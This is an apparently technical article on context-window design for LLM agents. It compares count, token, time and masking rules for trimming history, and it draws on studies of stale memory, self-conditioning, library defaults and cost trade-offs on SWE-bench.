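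The researchers also paired an agent that saw 2 rounds of history with one that saw 80, and both went through the same events. In the Trust Game, the Llama-4-Scout agent with the long history cooperated 28 percentage points less than the one with the short history. Bad luck in the early rounds is unlikely to explain the decline, because those rounds were the same for both agents.

### A test with the length held constant

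An 80-round history is longer than a 2-round history and also contains more defections, so length could still explain part of the decline. To test this, Liu and colleagues kept the history at 80 rounds in the Trust Game but replaced the older rounds with invented records of mutual cooperation. In the most extreme version, only the last 2 rounds were real. Cooperation rose substantially in all five models they tested, but it rose less when they kept more of the real rounds.

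The content of the records made a large difference even when their length was fixed. The test doesn't rule out an effect of length, because the invented rounds encouraged cooperation and could have outweighed a smaller loss caused by length. Measuring that loss would have required 78 rounds of neutral filler, like the blank spaces Du and colleagues used.

Liu and colleagues also tested agents that gave only their decision, without written reasoning. The decline in cooperation was then generally weaker and sometimes vanished. With 80 rounds in view, Llama-3.3-70B cooperated in every round of the Trust Game without reasoning and in 6.9% of rounds with it. They suggest that reasoning lets the model list past defections, which makes retaliation easier to justify.

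However, stable behaviour was not always good. Without reasoning, Gemma-3-12B earned the lowest possible group reward in the Public Goods Game at eight of the nine history lengths, which means it almost never cooperated. A long history can't do much harm to an agent that already ignores its partners. GPT-OSS-120B's average reward in the Trust Game still fell without reasoning, from 9.91 with 2 rounds of history to 4.38 with 80.

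Cooperation is only an indirect measure of decision quality. When two copies of a model play each other, the rewards suggest that a long history led to worse decisions. Gemma's average reward in the Trust Game fell from 8.59 to 5.19 with the long history. Pairs that always cooperated earned about 10, and pairs that almost never did earned about 4. But an agent that keeps trusting a partner who keeps defecting loses money. In the mixed pairs, the agent with the short history cooperated more because it could no longer see most of its partner's record.

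Similarly, if the café's supplier has delivered late on five of the last eight Fridays, the agent should know this when it chooses a delivery day. A window too short to include those late deliveries would make the agent a worse buyer. The experiment's warning applies mainly to agents that deal repeatedly with other agents that react to them. We can infer little from it about agents that search the web or repair software, because nobody retaliates against them in those tasks.

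### Facts that have gone out of date

An outdated fact does harm in a more direct way, because an agent can follow it to a wrong action. Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *TEPA*, give a condition for when a memory containing such facts is worse than no memory at all. Suppose an outdated value reaches the agent with probability ξ (xi), and the agent follows it with probability η (eta). Leaving that value in the memory then adds at least ξη to the error rate. If the facts that are still true raise the success rate by b compared with having no memory, the memory as a whole does harm when

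ξη > b

If the café agent sees an old milk price in half of its purchasing decisions and relies on it in 40% of those, its error rate rises by 0.5 × 0.4, or 20 percentage points. The rest of the memory is worth keeping visible only if it reduces the error rate by more than that.

Zhou and colleagues lead with a test in which the correct tool changed without notice during a series of tasks. After the change, agents with a memory that kept every item in use succeeded 21.0% of the time, compared with 30.9% for agents with no memory. The agents in this test were simple fixed programs, not language models. The result shows that a full record can be worse than none for an agent that trusts it, but it doesn't show how far language models trust theirs.

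A separate test gave a language model, DeepSeek-v4-Flash, 300 questions about facts that later statements had revised. The model answered 58.3% correctly when every statement was kept, 58.0% with a sliding window, and 89.0% when only the latest value of each fact was kept. The sliding window did not help because it can drop an old fact that is still true and keep a fairly recent one that is no longer true.

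*When Nothing Announces the Change* (Ren and Zhang, 2026) compares a real model with and without memory. The researchers gave Qwen3.8-27B, an open model, 700 tasks in simulated versions of everyday apps, such as paying a friend or finding the most-played song on a list. The agent attempted each task six times and could save notes between attempts. After the third attempt, the researchers changed the data that determined the right answer and gave the agent no sign of the change. In one example, a friend's phone number now belonged to a stranger. In a parallel set of control runs, the data stayed the same.

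Memory helped while the data stayed the same. Over the last three attempts, the agent succeeded 83.4% of the time with its notes and 72.4% without them. After the data changed without the agent being told, it succeeded 18.4% of the time with notes and 68.9% without. Across a slightly larger set of tasks, the agent had a saved answer from before the change in 1,260 of the later attempts at questions, and it submitted the outdated answer every time. On tasks that required an action, the agent with memory acted on the wrong target in 16.8% of attempts after the change, for example by paying the wrong person, compared with one of 849 attempts without memory.

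In the altered runs, every task changed in exactly the way that made the notes wrong, which is a far harsher test than ordinary use. Memory raised the success rate by 11 points when nothing had changed and lowered it by 50.5 points when something had. By a rough estimate from these figures, memory raises the overall success rate as long as fewer than about 18% of its uses follow a relevant change. This estimate counts all failures equally, although paying a stranger is much worse than running an extra search.

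Removing the notes would have forced the agent to look everything up again, which is an argument for limiting what it sees. But a recency window wouldn't have removed them in time, because the note that misled the agent on its fourth attempt could have come from its third. When Ren and Zhang instead had the software check the facts behind each note against the live data before reuse, success after a change rose to 70.6%.

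Other studies from 2026 found the same weakness in working systems. *Magnolia* (2026) describes an agent for computational chemistry whose stored notes contained an outdated setting. The agent reproduced the setting until somebody corrected the note, and then it completed the task in full. *SKILL.nb* (2026) moved 180 tasks on GitLab, a website for managing software projects, from version 15 to versions 16 and 18.9. Agents that started fresh did better on the newer versions, but memory built on version 15 made agents do worse there.

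Showing the new value beside the old one doesn't fully solve the problem. *When Does Memory Help?* found that agents given both values sometimes averaged them, asked the user or chose the old one, because nothing in the text indicated which was newer. In *MemSyco-Bench* (2026), an outdated memory could affect the answer even when the agent had recognized the newer one. *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?* (2026) gave DeepSeek-V4-Flash all the evidence needed for 306 LongMemEval questions, and the model still failed 36. Model judges from two families agreed that it had lost track of the current state in 16 of these, although people who checked such labels tended to find fewer cases. Better search could not have prevented those errors, because the model already had the evidence, but dating each entry or marking values that no longer hold might have helped.

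### Models that repeat their own mistakes

Even an accurate history can lead an agent to make more mistakes if it records the agent's earlier ones. Language models learn to continue text in keeping with what came before, and an agent's context consists largely of its own earlier steps. If several of those steps contain mistakes, the agent can become more likely to make another.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) tested models on long tasks, giving them the plan and all the knowledge needed so that they only had to execute the steps. The models were more likely to make a mistake when the context contained their own mistakes from earlier turns, an effect the researchers call *self-conditioning*. This effect added to the ordinary difficulty of long contexts, and larger models also showed it. Letting the model reason before it answered reduced the effect.

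Small changes in accuracy matter a great deal in long tasks. If an agent gets each step right with probability p, and the steps are independent, it completes n steps without a mistake with probability

pⁿ

If each step is independent, an agent with 99% accuracy per step has an even chance of completing 69 steps without a mistake, and raising accuracy to 99.9% extends that to 693 steps. Self-conditioning makes the steps dependent. In a hypothetical case where one early mistake lowers accuracy from 99% to 95% for the rest of the run, the expected number of further mistakes over the next 50 steps rises from 0.5 to 2.5.

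The repeated answers in Ren and Zhang's experiment look similar but have a different cause. They were right when the agent saved them and became wrong because the world changed. The Memory Curse doesn't separate imitation from the effect of the history's content, because each agent saw its own past defections as well as its partner's. An agent that defects after 40 rounds of mutual defection may be punishing its partner or continuing its own habit, and we can't tell which from the choice alone.

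A recency window only partly protects an agent from the influence of its own mistakes. It removes a mistake from 50 turns ago but keeps one from the last turn, and if the agent is stuck in a loop of failing commands, the window may contain nothing but failures. Yet an agent that no longer sees that a command failed may well try it again. A harness could avoid both problems by replacing a run of failures with one line that names the command and the error. The line has to be accurate, because rewriting experience can introduce new errors. In *Useful memories become faulty*, Dylan Zhang reports that after GPT-5.4 had repeatedly rewritten correct solutions into general lessons, it failed 54% of the puzzles it had previously solved with no memory.

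### Keeping or discarding earlier reasoning

A model produces each new token from everything before it, including its own reasoning so far. Chroma tested the effect of long output by asking models to copy a run of one repeated word with a single different word in it, at lengths from 25 to 10,000 words. Accuracy fell as the run grew. Some models kept repeating the common word until they reached their output limit, and others produced words that weren't in the original.

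The provider's rules and the harness determine whether an agent's reasoning stays in its context on later calls. If the harness kept everything, an agent that writes 1,500 tokens of reasoning per turn would have 150,000 after 100 turns. Those tokens may contain the only record of why the agent chose a supplier or ruled out a repair. They also contain guesses that later results disproved.

Lindenbauer and colleagues' coding agents succeeded without their old observations. This fits the idea that an agent's own reasoning about raw output can replace the output itself, but the experiment didn't include a test without that reasoning.

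*When Does a Memory Descendant Need Repair?* (2026) measured the harm from keeping an earlier conclusion after its basis has changed. The researchers corrected a fact in an agent's memory but left in place a conclusion the agent had drawn from the old version. Across 462 questions, accuracy was 90.7%. Deleting the outdated conclusion raised it to 99.6%. Replacing the conclusion with an unrelated statement of the same form and length raised accuracy to 99.1%, so nearly all the harm came from what the conclusion said rather than the space it occupied.

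The café agent could run into this problem after the owner corrects Saturday's expected milk use from 38 litres to 50. If the agent's earlier line "24 litres will be enough" stays in view, the agent sees the right figure alongside a wrong conclusion based on the old one. Discarding all earlier reasoning would prevent the error, but the agent would have to work everything out again. Discarding only the reasoning that depended on the corrected figure would require less rework, but the harness would have to record which facts each conclusion came from.

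Fresh reasoning, written just before a decision, made models repeat fewer mistakes in Sinha and colleagues' tests but retaliate more in Liu and colleagues' games. The difference between the tasks probably explains this. A model executing a known plan can use its reasoning to work out the correct next step, whatever it did before, but a model deciding whether to trust a partner has little to reason from except the partner's record, so more reasoning makes it focus more on past defections.

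### The case for better models instead of caps

If these weaknesses come from training, a designer might do better to wait for improved models than to hide history from current ones. The evidence on length favours this view. In Du and colleagues' tests, blank filler severely impaired the performance of small open models but barely affected GPT-4o on most tasks, and by late 2026 replaying the full history was a strong baseline for accuracy. Capping the history may therefore remove useful information to avoid a length effect that the next model won't have.

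Training can also change how a model reacts to what it reads. Liu and colleagues trained Mistral 7B further on examples of reasoning about long-term benefits, all taken from the Public Goods Game. With 80 rounds in view, its cooperation in that game rose from 50.3% to 99.9%. In the Trust Game, which the training examples didn't cover, it rose from 34.8% to 100%. The model's general abilities stayed about the same. However, 98% of the training examples ended in a cooperative choice, so the model may have learned to cooperate whatever the history contained, which would make it a poor buyer for the café because it would trust every supplier completely.

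Errors from outdated facts are harder to fix with training, because even a model that reads a log well can't learn from it about a change the log doesn't mention. The model can instead learn to check whether a fact is still current. In *Recall or Recheck?* (2026), agents on a simulated phone had to decide from each request whether to search their memory, look at the phone's apps or do both, and the stronger agents adapted their choice to the task. Giving them records up to the present improved their answers about current facts but worsened their answers about the past, because later records competed with earlier ones. Overall success changed by less than three points, so more history neither clearly helped nor clearly hurt in that setting.

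Checking whether a value has changed takes extra calls, and an agent has to infer that it may have changed before it will check. Until models do this reliably, the harness can remove values known to be out of date. In Zhou and colleagues' test, removing them improved results by about 31 points over keeping everything, while the sliding window brought no improvement.

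## Choosing the rule: by count, by tokens, by time or by type

A designer who caps an agent's history has to choose what to count. The last ten events, the last 4,000 tokens and the last hour can cover very different parts of the same log. A rule can also select by type, for example by dropping old tool results while keeping every instruction. Each rule fixes one quantity and lets the others vary, and it tends to fail when the designer assumed that one of the others was fixed too.

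### Counting events or turns

The simplest rule keeps the newest N entries of the log:

```
last_events(log, N):
    return the newest N entries of log
```

Google's Agent Development Kit (ADK), a library for building agents, offers this rule as the option `num_recent_events`. Google's *Interface GetSessionConfig* defines it as "the number of recent events to retrieve", and the example in *Runtime Configuration* sets it to 50.

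A count rule guarantees how many entries the model reads, but not the time they span or their length in tokens. Ten events may cover one second of a busy price feed or a week of emails to a café. They may total 300 tokens, or 300,000 if one of them is a database export. Connecting a new source of events also shortens the time covered. A second price feed as busy as the first halves it, even if N stays the same.

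A window of the agent's last N turns guarantees N complete steps of its own work, but the size of a turn varies, especially between models. *E-Commerce Bench* (Fan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) had 18 models run simulated online shops for a year. Kimi K2.6 added 431 tokens per turn and GPT-5.5 added 2,759. At those rates, a window of 50 turns holds about 22,000 tokens for Kimi and 138,000 for GPT-5.5, which exceeds the test's limit of 128,000. A designer who changes the model but keeps N may get a much larger bill or exceed the context limit.

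Chat software often counts user turns instead. In OpenAI's *Context Engineering* (2025), a recipe that OpenAI has since archived, a turn is a user message and everything that follows it until the next user message. The code finds the Nth user message from the end and keeps everything from there on:

```
last_user_turns(log, N):
    count = 0
    for each position i, from newest to oldest:
        if log[i] is a user message:
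            count = count + 1
            if count == N:
                return log from i to the end
    return log
```

The model therefore sees the whole exchange for each of the last N requests, including tool results. OpenAI warns that a single huge result, a "token spike", can overflow the context even after trimming. If the user writes only once, as in the café's milk order, the rule drops nothing, however many steps the agent takes.

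The result also depends on how the log labels its entries. OpenAI's code counts any entry with the role "user" as a new turn. In Anthropic's format, tool results also arrive in user messages, but Anthropic's own turn count ignores messages that contain only tool results. If a developer ran OpenAI's code unchanged on a log in Anthropic's format, each tool result would count as a new user turn. The trimmed history could then begin with a tool result without the call that produced it. OpenAI tells developers to adjust the test for a user message if their format differs.

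### Counting tokens

A token limit works backwards from the newest entry until the next one would not fit:

```
last_tokens(log, K):
    kept = empty list
    for each entry, from newest to oldest:
        if size(kept) + size(entry) > K:
            stop
        put entry at the front of kept
    return kept
```

*BudgetBench* (2026), a protocol for comparing memory strategies under fixed budgets, uses this method as its simplest baseline and always keeps the system prompt. The method needs no extra model calls or separate store. Its main weakness is that it drops older evidence that may be decisive.

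K is the only one of these limits that directly controls the size of the input. The number of events that fit depends on their length, so one long entry can push out everything before it. In the café example, a limit of 2,000 tokens on whole turns of history would leave the fourth call with only turn 3. Turn 2 includes the supplier's catalogue and is 1,970 tokens long, so it doesn't fit beside turn 3 and the loop stops. The stock figure from turn 1 is lost too, although that turn is only 120 tokens long. Skipping turn 2 and continuing would keep the stock figure but leave a gap in the history. If the newest entry alone is larger than K, the rule as written returns nothing.

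Many harnesses therefore shorten long tool results first. OpenSearch, an open-source search engine that can also run agents, has a separate limit for tool results, set to 100,000 characters in one of its examples. To stay under 30,000 tokens, the agent system in *GenericAgent* (2026) keeps only the beginning and end of each long tool output, then drops the oldest messages if the total is still too large. It also inserts a block of task-critical information into the context throughout the run. Keeping both ends suits a test log, which usually has the command at the top and the outcome at the bottom, but it would cut milk from the catalogue if milk were listed in the middle.

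The limit also has to leave room for new tokens. In *HiMPO* (2026), a paper on training agents to manage their own memory, the harness starts dropping old material when the prompt exceeds 80% of the budget at the start of a turn. Fan and colleagues started removing tokens at 120,000 out of a limit of 128,000, and aimed to remove 60,000 at once. Removing a large block at once helps keep caching useful.

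They also counted every model's text with the same tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. Models split text differently, so the same K would otherwise allow some models more text than others. Over 90 simulated years, the harness made 1,495 cuts, or about 17 a year. Kimi K2.6 took 1,017 turns and Claude Opus 4.7 took 432, yet each lost about three and a half windows' worth of text, because Opus added more than twice as much per turn. Under a token limit, how fast an agent loses history depends on how much text it adds, which may have little to do with how long it has been working.

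### Keeping everything since a given time

A time limit keeps every entry from a chosen moment onwards:

```
since(log, T):
    return every entry of log with time >= T
```

A time window includes every event from the chosen period, which matters when the agent has to report on the last hour or add up the day's orders. But the number of events can vary widely. An hour of market data may contain thousands, while a 24-hour window can be empty on Monday morning if a café shuts on Sundays. A harness can avoid both extremes by adding a minimum number of events and a maximum number of tokens.

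A time-based window may or may not include events stamped exactly at its start time. Google's documentation describes the ADK's `after_timestamp` option as retrieving events "after this timestamp". Read strictly, a window that starts at 09:00 leaves out an instruction stamped exactly 09:00. The designer should test whether the software includes such events, or set the start slightly early.

An event also has two times, when it happened and when it reached the log. Suppose an agent runs every hour and reads the events of the past hour. A trade goes through at 12:55, but the broker reports it at 13:05. At 13:00 the report hasn't arrived, and at 14:00 the trade is more than an hour old, so the agent never sees it if the rule uses the time of the event. A rule that uses arrival time includes the trade at 14:00.

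Arrival time causes the opposite problem with delayed data. A price from 12:55 that arrives at 13:59 looks like the latest price, although newer ones arrived before it. It is usually safest to select entries by arrival time, so that each one appears at least once, and to print the event time beside it. The harness should take all arrival times from one clock, because the clocks on two machines can differ by a fraction of a second, which is enough to drop the newest entry.

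Storage settings can also impose a time limit, which a designer may overlook. OpenAI's *Sessions* describes an encrypted store for conversation history whose contents can expire, after ten minutes in the example. That may be a sensible privacy setting for a chat, but an agent waiting days for a delivery would lose its history before the delivery arrived.

### Masking old observations

The rules so far treat all entries alike. *Observation masking* goes by type: it removes what the tools returned and keeps what the agent thought and did. Lindenbauer and colleagues define it with a window of M turns. When the agent is about to take turn t, the harness replaces the observation of any turn i that came before t − M:

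```
mask(history, t, M):
    for each turn i in history:
        if i < t − M:
            replace observation i with a placeholder
    return history
```

With M = 10, an agent about to take turn 25 reads the observations of turns 15 to 24 in full and placeholders for turns 1 to 14, such as "Previous 8 lines omitted for brevity." The placeholder marks the omission, and the original call is still there, so the model can run it again. An ordinary recency window removes old turns without leaving a placeholder or the call.

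Masking guarantees that the agent keeps a record of its own actions, but it doesn't limit the total length of the history. If an agent adds 2,000 tokens a turn and 84% of them are observations, the share Lindenbauer and colleagues measured in coding work, each masked turn still takes up about 330 tokens, including its placeholder. After 100 turns the history is about 50,000 tokens long, compared with 200,000 without masking, and a million-token window fills after roughly 3,000 turns instead of 500. A very long run therefore needs a second rule that limits the total length.

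The value of keeping old reasoning and actions is less certain. Lindenbauer and colleagues argue that deleting whole turns breaks the agent's chain of reasoning and hurts its performance, but they also cite another group's study in which deleting whole turns worked about as well as summarizing them and cost less. Masking is a well-tested choice for coding agents, but the case against dropping old turns is weaker than Lindenbauer and colleagues suggest.

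Anthropic offers a form of masking on its servers. Once the prompt passes a set size, the server replaces the oldest tool results with placeholders but keeps the calls visible unless the developer asks to clear them too. The `exclude_tools` option lists tools whose results should never be cleared. The café's designer could include the order tool, so that order confirmations stay while old stock readings and catalogues are cleared. On Anthropic's recent models, server-side clearing never invalidates the model's saved reasoning, whereas edits by the developer's own program can.

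Types can be finer than "observation". A harness could keep only the newest price of each stock, since each price replaces the one before, and keep every instruction until someone withdraws it. This takes more work than counting, because the harness has to track which entries replace which, but it is closer to what helped in Zhou and colleagues' test of revised facts.

### Where a cut may fall

Cutting the history in the wrong place can make it incoherent or cause the model's interface to reject it. Most often, the cut separates a tool call from its result. If the call is removed, the agent sees a result without the request that produced it. If the result is missing, the call can look unfinished and the agent may repeat it, which is harmless for a stock check but expensive for an order.

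Software differs in how it keeps tool calls and their results together. Google's *Class ContextFilterPlugin* describes a filter for the ADK that keeps the last N model turns and widens the window if it would otherwise exclude the call behind a result. *HiMPO*'s recency rule drops each call together with its result. Because a model can request several tools in one reply, Fan and colleagues' harness treats the reply and all its results as one group and removes either the whole group or none of it. A designer who uses a plain count of events should check what happens when the Nth event from the end is a tool result.

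Cutting at whole user turns gives the same protection on a larger scale, but a second limit can undo it. OpenAI's recipe trims to whole turns, then lets the caller request only the newest few items, which may start in the middle of a turn. Requesting zero items returns all of them, because a Python slice that starts at minus zero starts at the beginning. A designer who wants to test the agent with no history would naturally choose zero, so that case is worth checking separately.

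Some entries should be exempt from the cut, which engineers call *pinning*. Fan and colleagues pinned the system message, the first user turn and the two newest groups. OpenAI's recipe keeps the agent's standing instructions outside the trimmed history, so trimming never removes them, but it can remove the user's original request. Pinning the opening is enough when the user states everything at the start. But if the café owner sends a new spending limit on Wednesday, that message is in the middle of the log and can be cut. The harness then has to recognize such messages or give the owner a separate place to enter rules.

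Pinned entries also take up space that the rule can't free. Fan and colleagues' harness removes groups until it has freed 60,000 tokens or has no removable groups left. Strands Agents, an open-source agent library, raises an error when a request has overflowed and it can't cut any further, according to its reference page *SlidingWindowConversationManager*. If a pinned policy document fills a small window, an error is better than an agent that runs without seeing its latest results.

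### Defaults in current software

Several widely used libraries apply no cap unless the developer sets one. For example, Google's *GetSessionConfig* leaves both the number of events and the start time empty by default. The table lists the documented defaults for each rule.

| Software | What the rule does | Default |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Agents SDK sessions | Stores the conversation and sends it again | Full history |
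| OpenAI trimming recipe, archived | Keeps the last N user turns | 8 turns |
| Strands Agents sliding window | Keeps the last N messages | 40 messages, none pinned |
| Google ADK session options | Load the last N events, or events after a given time | Neither set, so full history |
| Google ADK context filter | Keeps the last N model turns | Not set, so no effect |
| Anthropic tool-result clearing | Masks old tool results | Off; when on, starts above 100,000 input tokens and keeps the last 3 tool uses |

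LangChain's *ClearToolUsesEdit* describes a version of Anthropic's rule with the same two figures, 100,000 tokens and 3 tool results. LangChain probably copied the figures, so the match shouldn't count as independent evidence that 3 is a good number.

Some defaults don't behave as their names suggest. Strands applies its 40-message window at the end of a run unless the developer asks for it before each model call, so an agent that makes a long series of tool calls can exceed 40 messages during the run. It also shortens large tool results, starting with the oldest, to their first and last 200 characters, but only after a request is too large for the model. In OpenAI's recipe, the class defaults to 8 turns, but the worked example sets 3 under a comment that still mentions 8.

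OpenSearch sets the window size separately from the threshold that triggers a cut. Its example keeps only the newest 6 messages once the history exceeds 20. As with any block rule, the agent sees less history after each cut, so a test run just before a cut will make the agent look better informed than it usually is.

The libraries also handle dropped entries differently. OpenAI's recipe deletes them from its own store, and Strands edits the agent's message list directly. Anthropic's clearing changes only what the model reads and leaves the developer's copy complete. With OpenAI's recipe or Strands, the designer needs a separate log to check later which entries had been dropped, or to try a larger window on the same run.

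A limit on a database query can select the oldest events instead of the newest. Google Cloud's *google.cloud.aiplatform v1.types.ListEventsRequest* describes requests to a hosted store of agent sessions, which by default returns at most 100 events per request, oldest first. A harness that reads only the first batch gets the beginning of a long session and none of its recent events. To get those, the developer has to request descending order or fetch the remaining batches.

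OpenAI's *Module*, a page in its Ruby reference, describes a `truncation` setting for requests that exceed the context window. By default, these requests fail. With `auto`, the API drops items from the start of the conversation until the rest fits, which avoids the error but can silently remove the user's original request.

### One trading log under every rule

Suppose a trading agent manages a portfolio that starts the day in cash. At 09:00 the client writes that the agent may hold at most 40% of the portfolio in any one stock. At 09:05 the agent buys stock A for 35% of the portfolio, and the broker confirms. From 09:06 the log receives one price update a minute, each about 40 tokens long. By 14:00 the log holds 298 entries: the client's message, the order, the confirmation and 295 price updates. Stock A has risen and fallen back to its 09:05 price, and the agent is considering buying another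 20%.

The table shows what each rule lets the model read at that moment, apart from a system prompt that contains neither fact.

| Rule | What the model reads | Sees the 40% limit? | Sees the 35% purchase? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last 10 events | Prices since 13:51 | No | No |
| Last 8 user turns, prices logged as user messages | Prices since 13:53 | No | No |
| Last 8 user turns, prices logged as another type | Everything | Yes | Yes |
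| Last 4,000 tokens | Prices since 12:21 | No | No |
| Last 2 hours | Prices since 12:00 | No | No |
| Old observations masked, newest 10 kept | Client's message, order, 286 placeholders, 10 prices | Yes | The order, without its confirmation |
| Last 10 events, first message pinned | Client's message, prices since 13:51 | Yes | No |
| First 100 events, by mistake | Everything up to 10:42 | Yes | Yes, but with old prices |

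With a window of the last ten events, the model sees ten prices and no reason not to buy. It buys another 20%, which brings stock A to 55% of the portfolio, well over the client's limit. N would have to be at least 297 to include the order and 298 to include the limit, and both numbers rise by one every minute.

Pinning the client's message doesn't prevent the mistake. The context then includes the 40% limit but no record of any holdings, so buying 20% looks safe. Masking works better because it keeps the agent's own actions, including the order, but it hides the broker's confirmation. If the broker had filled only half the order, the agent would act as if it owned twice as much of the stock as it did.

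Separate time limits for each type, say five minutes for prices and two hours for positions, fail for the same reason as the general two-hour limit. At 14:00 the purchase is nearly five hours old, so the limit hides it, but the agent still owns the shares.

What should be recent is the reading of the current state. Jiang (2026), in *Context Lake*, proposes a limit Δ (delta) on the time between retrieving a fact and acting on it:

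decision time − retrieval time < Δ

If the harness fetches the holdings from the broker at 14:00:00 and the agent decides at 14:00:03, the gap is three seconds, even though the purchase was made that morning. Jiang works at Tacnode, which is building a system of this kind. The paper covers several agents that share resources, and Jiang says its requirements don't apply to an agent working alone in its own context. They would apply here if a second agent or the client traded on the same account, because the first agent's log might not contain those trades, however long it is.

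As with the café's open orders, the remedy is to include the facts in every call:

Limit: at most 40% of the portfolio in any one stock (client, 09:00).
Holdings at 14:00: stock A 35%, cash 65%.

The model can work out from these two lines that it may buy at most another 5%. The harness should get the holdings from the broker instead of adding up past orders, because a stock's share of the portfolio changes with its price. If stock A had risen 10% since the purchase, it would make up about 37% of the portfolio, but the order in the log would still show 35%. The order tool can also refuse any purchase that would break a limit this simple, which protects the client even when the model overlooks the two lines.

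### Matching rules to tasks

OpenAI recommends keeping the last N turns when a conversation consists of separate, independent tasks and recent steps matter far more than distant ones. It advises against simply cutting off older turns in planning or coaching, where the agent has to carry decisions forward and may need a summary of the older part. If an agent makes commitments that outlast the window, as in the trading log, it also needs to see the current state, whichever unit sets the window.

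Many systems will need two rules, one suited to the task and a token limit as a backstop. The size of the window is a separate decision.

| Kind of task | Rule to start with | What to add |
|---|---|---|
| Short job that fits comfortably in the context window | No cap | An error on overflow, so that nothing disappears silently |
| Customer support with separate requests | Last N user turns | Open case numbers and promises to the customer; a length limit for tool results |
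| Coding or web research with long tool output | Mask old observations | A token limit for very long runs; exemptions for results that are hard to get again |
| Small model or strict budget per call | Last K tokens, dropping each call with its results | Pinned task; shortened oversized results |
| Reporting on a period, such as the last hour's alarms | Everything since a given time, selected by arrival | A maximum size |
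| Watching a feed in which new values replace old ones | Newest value from each source | A few earlier values if the trend matters |
| Trading, purchasing or booking | A short window of events or turns | Current holdings or open orders, and the rules in force, in every call |

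## Setting the size of the window

The window size an agent needs depends mainly on how quickly old information stops mattering. Mathematicians have made this idea precise for simple agents, and their conditions help explain why a ten-turn window worked well in one coding agent and badly in another.

### When recent observations are enough

The theory concerns *partially observed Markov decision processes*, problems in which the agent can't see the true state of the world. At each step it receives an observation, which is a clue to the state, and chooses an action, which has a cost. The state then changes with known probabilities.

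The best policy may depend on the whole history, but only because the history helps the agent estimate the current state. If two agents start with different estimates, and their estimates soon converge after they receive the same observations, then earlier events matter little and a window that covers those observations is nearly as good as the full record.

Kara and Yüksel (2020), in *Near Optimality of Finite Memory Feedback Policies*, calculate how much a window can lose. Let J(N) be the lowest expected cost an agent can achieve with a window of N steps, and J* the lowest it can achieve with the full history. Under their conditions,

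J(N) − J* ≤ K × (αβ)^N

The discount factor β, between 0 and 1, makes later costs count for less, and K is a constant. Each extra step in the window multiplies the limit on the loss by αβ. The value of α comes from two measures of overlap:

α = (1 − δ(T)) × (2 − δ(Q))

Here δ(T) is high if the world's next state depends little on its current state, and δ(Q) is high if different states produce similar observations. Both range from 0 to 1.

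The theorem requires α to be below 1, which in practice means that the effect of past states on the environment must fade quickly. It also requires the discount factor β to be below 1/(4α_Z + 1), where α_Z bounds how much a change in the agent's current estimate can change its next one. If α_Z is 1, a cost one step ahead must count for less than a fifth of an immediate one, which is heavier discounting than most practical agents should use.

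Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi (2022), in *Planning in Observable POMDPs in Quasipolynomial Time*, need no condition on how the world changes. They require every observation to be informative. If two estimates of the state differ by some amount, the observations they predict must differ by at least γ (gamma) times that amount. The expected gap between the estimate from the full history and an estimate from the last t steps is then at most

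S × (1 − γ⁴)^t

where S is the number of possible states. It follows that some near-optimal policy needs only a short window, whose length grows with the logarithm of the length of the run. Doubling the run adds a fixed number of steps to the window.

Both results assume that the designer knows all the probabilities and can compute a good policy from them. A language model works from text and may use it badly, so the formulas can't give N for a real agent, but they do show which properties of a task make a short window safe.

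### A worked example

Suppose a delivery route is either open or blocked. At each step it has a 5% chance of switching, and a sensor reports the true state 80% of the time. The agent has to say whether the route is open now. The table shows how often the agent is right if it makes the best possible use of its last N readings.

| Readings in view | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 7 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
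| Correct answers | 80.0% | 80.0% | 85.8% | 85.9% | 87.2% | 87.5% | about 88% |

A second reading doesn't help. If it agrees with the newest one, the answer stays the same, and if it disagrees, the newest one is more reliable. With three readings, the two older ones can outvote the newest when it is wrong, which adds nearly six percentage points. Together, all the readings after the third add only about two more points.

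The gains level off because old readings lose their bearing on the present. A reading from k steps ago matches the current state with probability

0.5 + 0.3 × 0.9^k

That is 60% after ten steps, 54% after twenty and hardly better than a coin toss after fifty.

In this example γ is 0.6, so Golowich and colleagues' result applies. Their formula guarantees an expected gap below 0.1 (five percentage points in the estimated chance that the route is open) once the window reaches 22 steps. The table shows that far fewer steps are enough. Kara and Yüksel's theorem gives no guarantee here, because it requires α to be below 1 and α is 0.9 × 1.6, or 1.44. The route would have to switch more than 18.75% of the time to meet that condition. A short window still works in the example, and Kara and Yüksel note that estimates can converge even when their condition fails.

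An instruction stated only once is lost when it leaves the window. Suppose the owner's first message says whether the agent may use a toll road, both answers are equally likely, and no later event mentions it. The agent is always right while the message is in the window, but only half the time after it drops out, however many later events it can see. Increasing the window from 10 events to 100 delays the failure by 90 events, but only a window as long as the run prevents it.

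In Golowich and colleagues' terms, γ is zero for this instruction because later observations look the same whichever answer the owner gave. Pinning the instruction solves the problem by including it in every call. The designer can then choose N for the information that goes out of date, such as the sensor readings.

### Five model setups on 500 software tasks

The fullest comparison of capped and uncapped agents on practical work comes from JetBrains, a company that makes programming tools. Lindenbauer and colleagues ran SWE-agent on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, with a limit of 250 turns each. They tested five model setups with the full history, with observations masked after ten turns, and with summaries. A model wrote the summaries, condensing 21 turns at a time and leaving the newest ten unaltered.

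| Model setup | Solved: full history | Solved: masking | Solved: summaries | Cost per task: full | Cost: masking | Cost: summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 17.0% | 15.0% | 16.0% | $1.12 | $0.55 | $0.50 |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking | 23.0% | 24.6% | 24.8% | $0.51 | $0.46 | $0.51 |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 53.4% | 54.8% | 53.8% | $1.29 | $0.61 | $0.64 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 32.8% | 35.6% | 36.0% | $0.41 | $0.18 | $0.24 |
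| Gemini 2.5 Flash, thinking | 40.4% | 36.4% | 31.4% | $0.56 | $0.24 | $0.25 |

Masking cut the cost by 51% to 57% in four setups. The exception was Qwen3-32B with thinking, whose median run lasted only 15 turns. That left little time for masking to take effect, and the first summary came only after 31 turns.

Only Gemini 2.5 Flash with thinking showed a significant change in problems solved, falling from 40.4% to 36.4% with masking and to 31.4% with summaries. The study doesn't explain the drop. Without thinking, the same model did slightly better with either method, so a window that suits a model may not suit it after its reasoning setting changes. The other setups showed no significant change but could still have had a modest loss. For Qwen3-32B without thinking, the plausible effect of masking ranged from 5 points worse to 1 point better.

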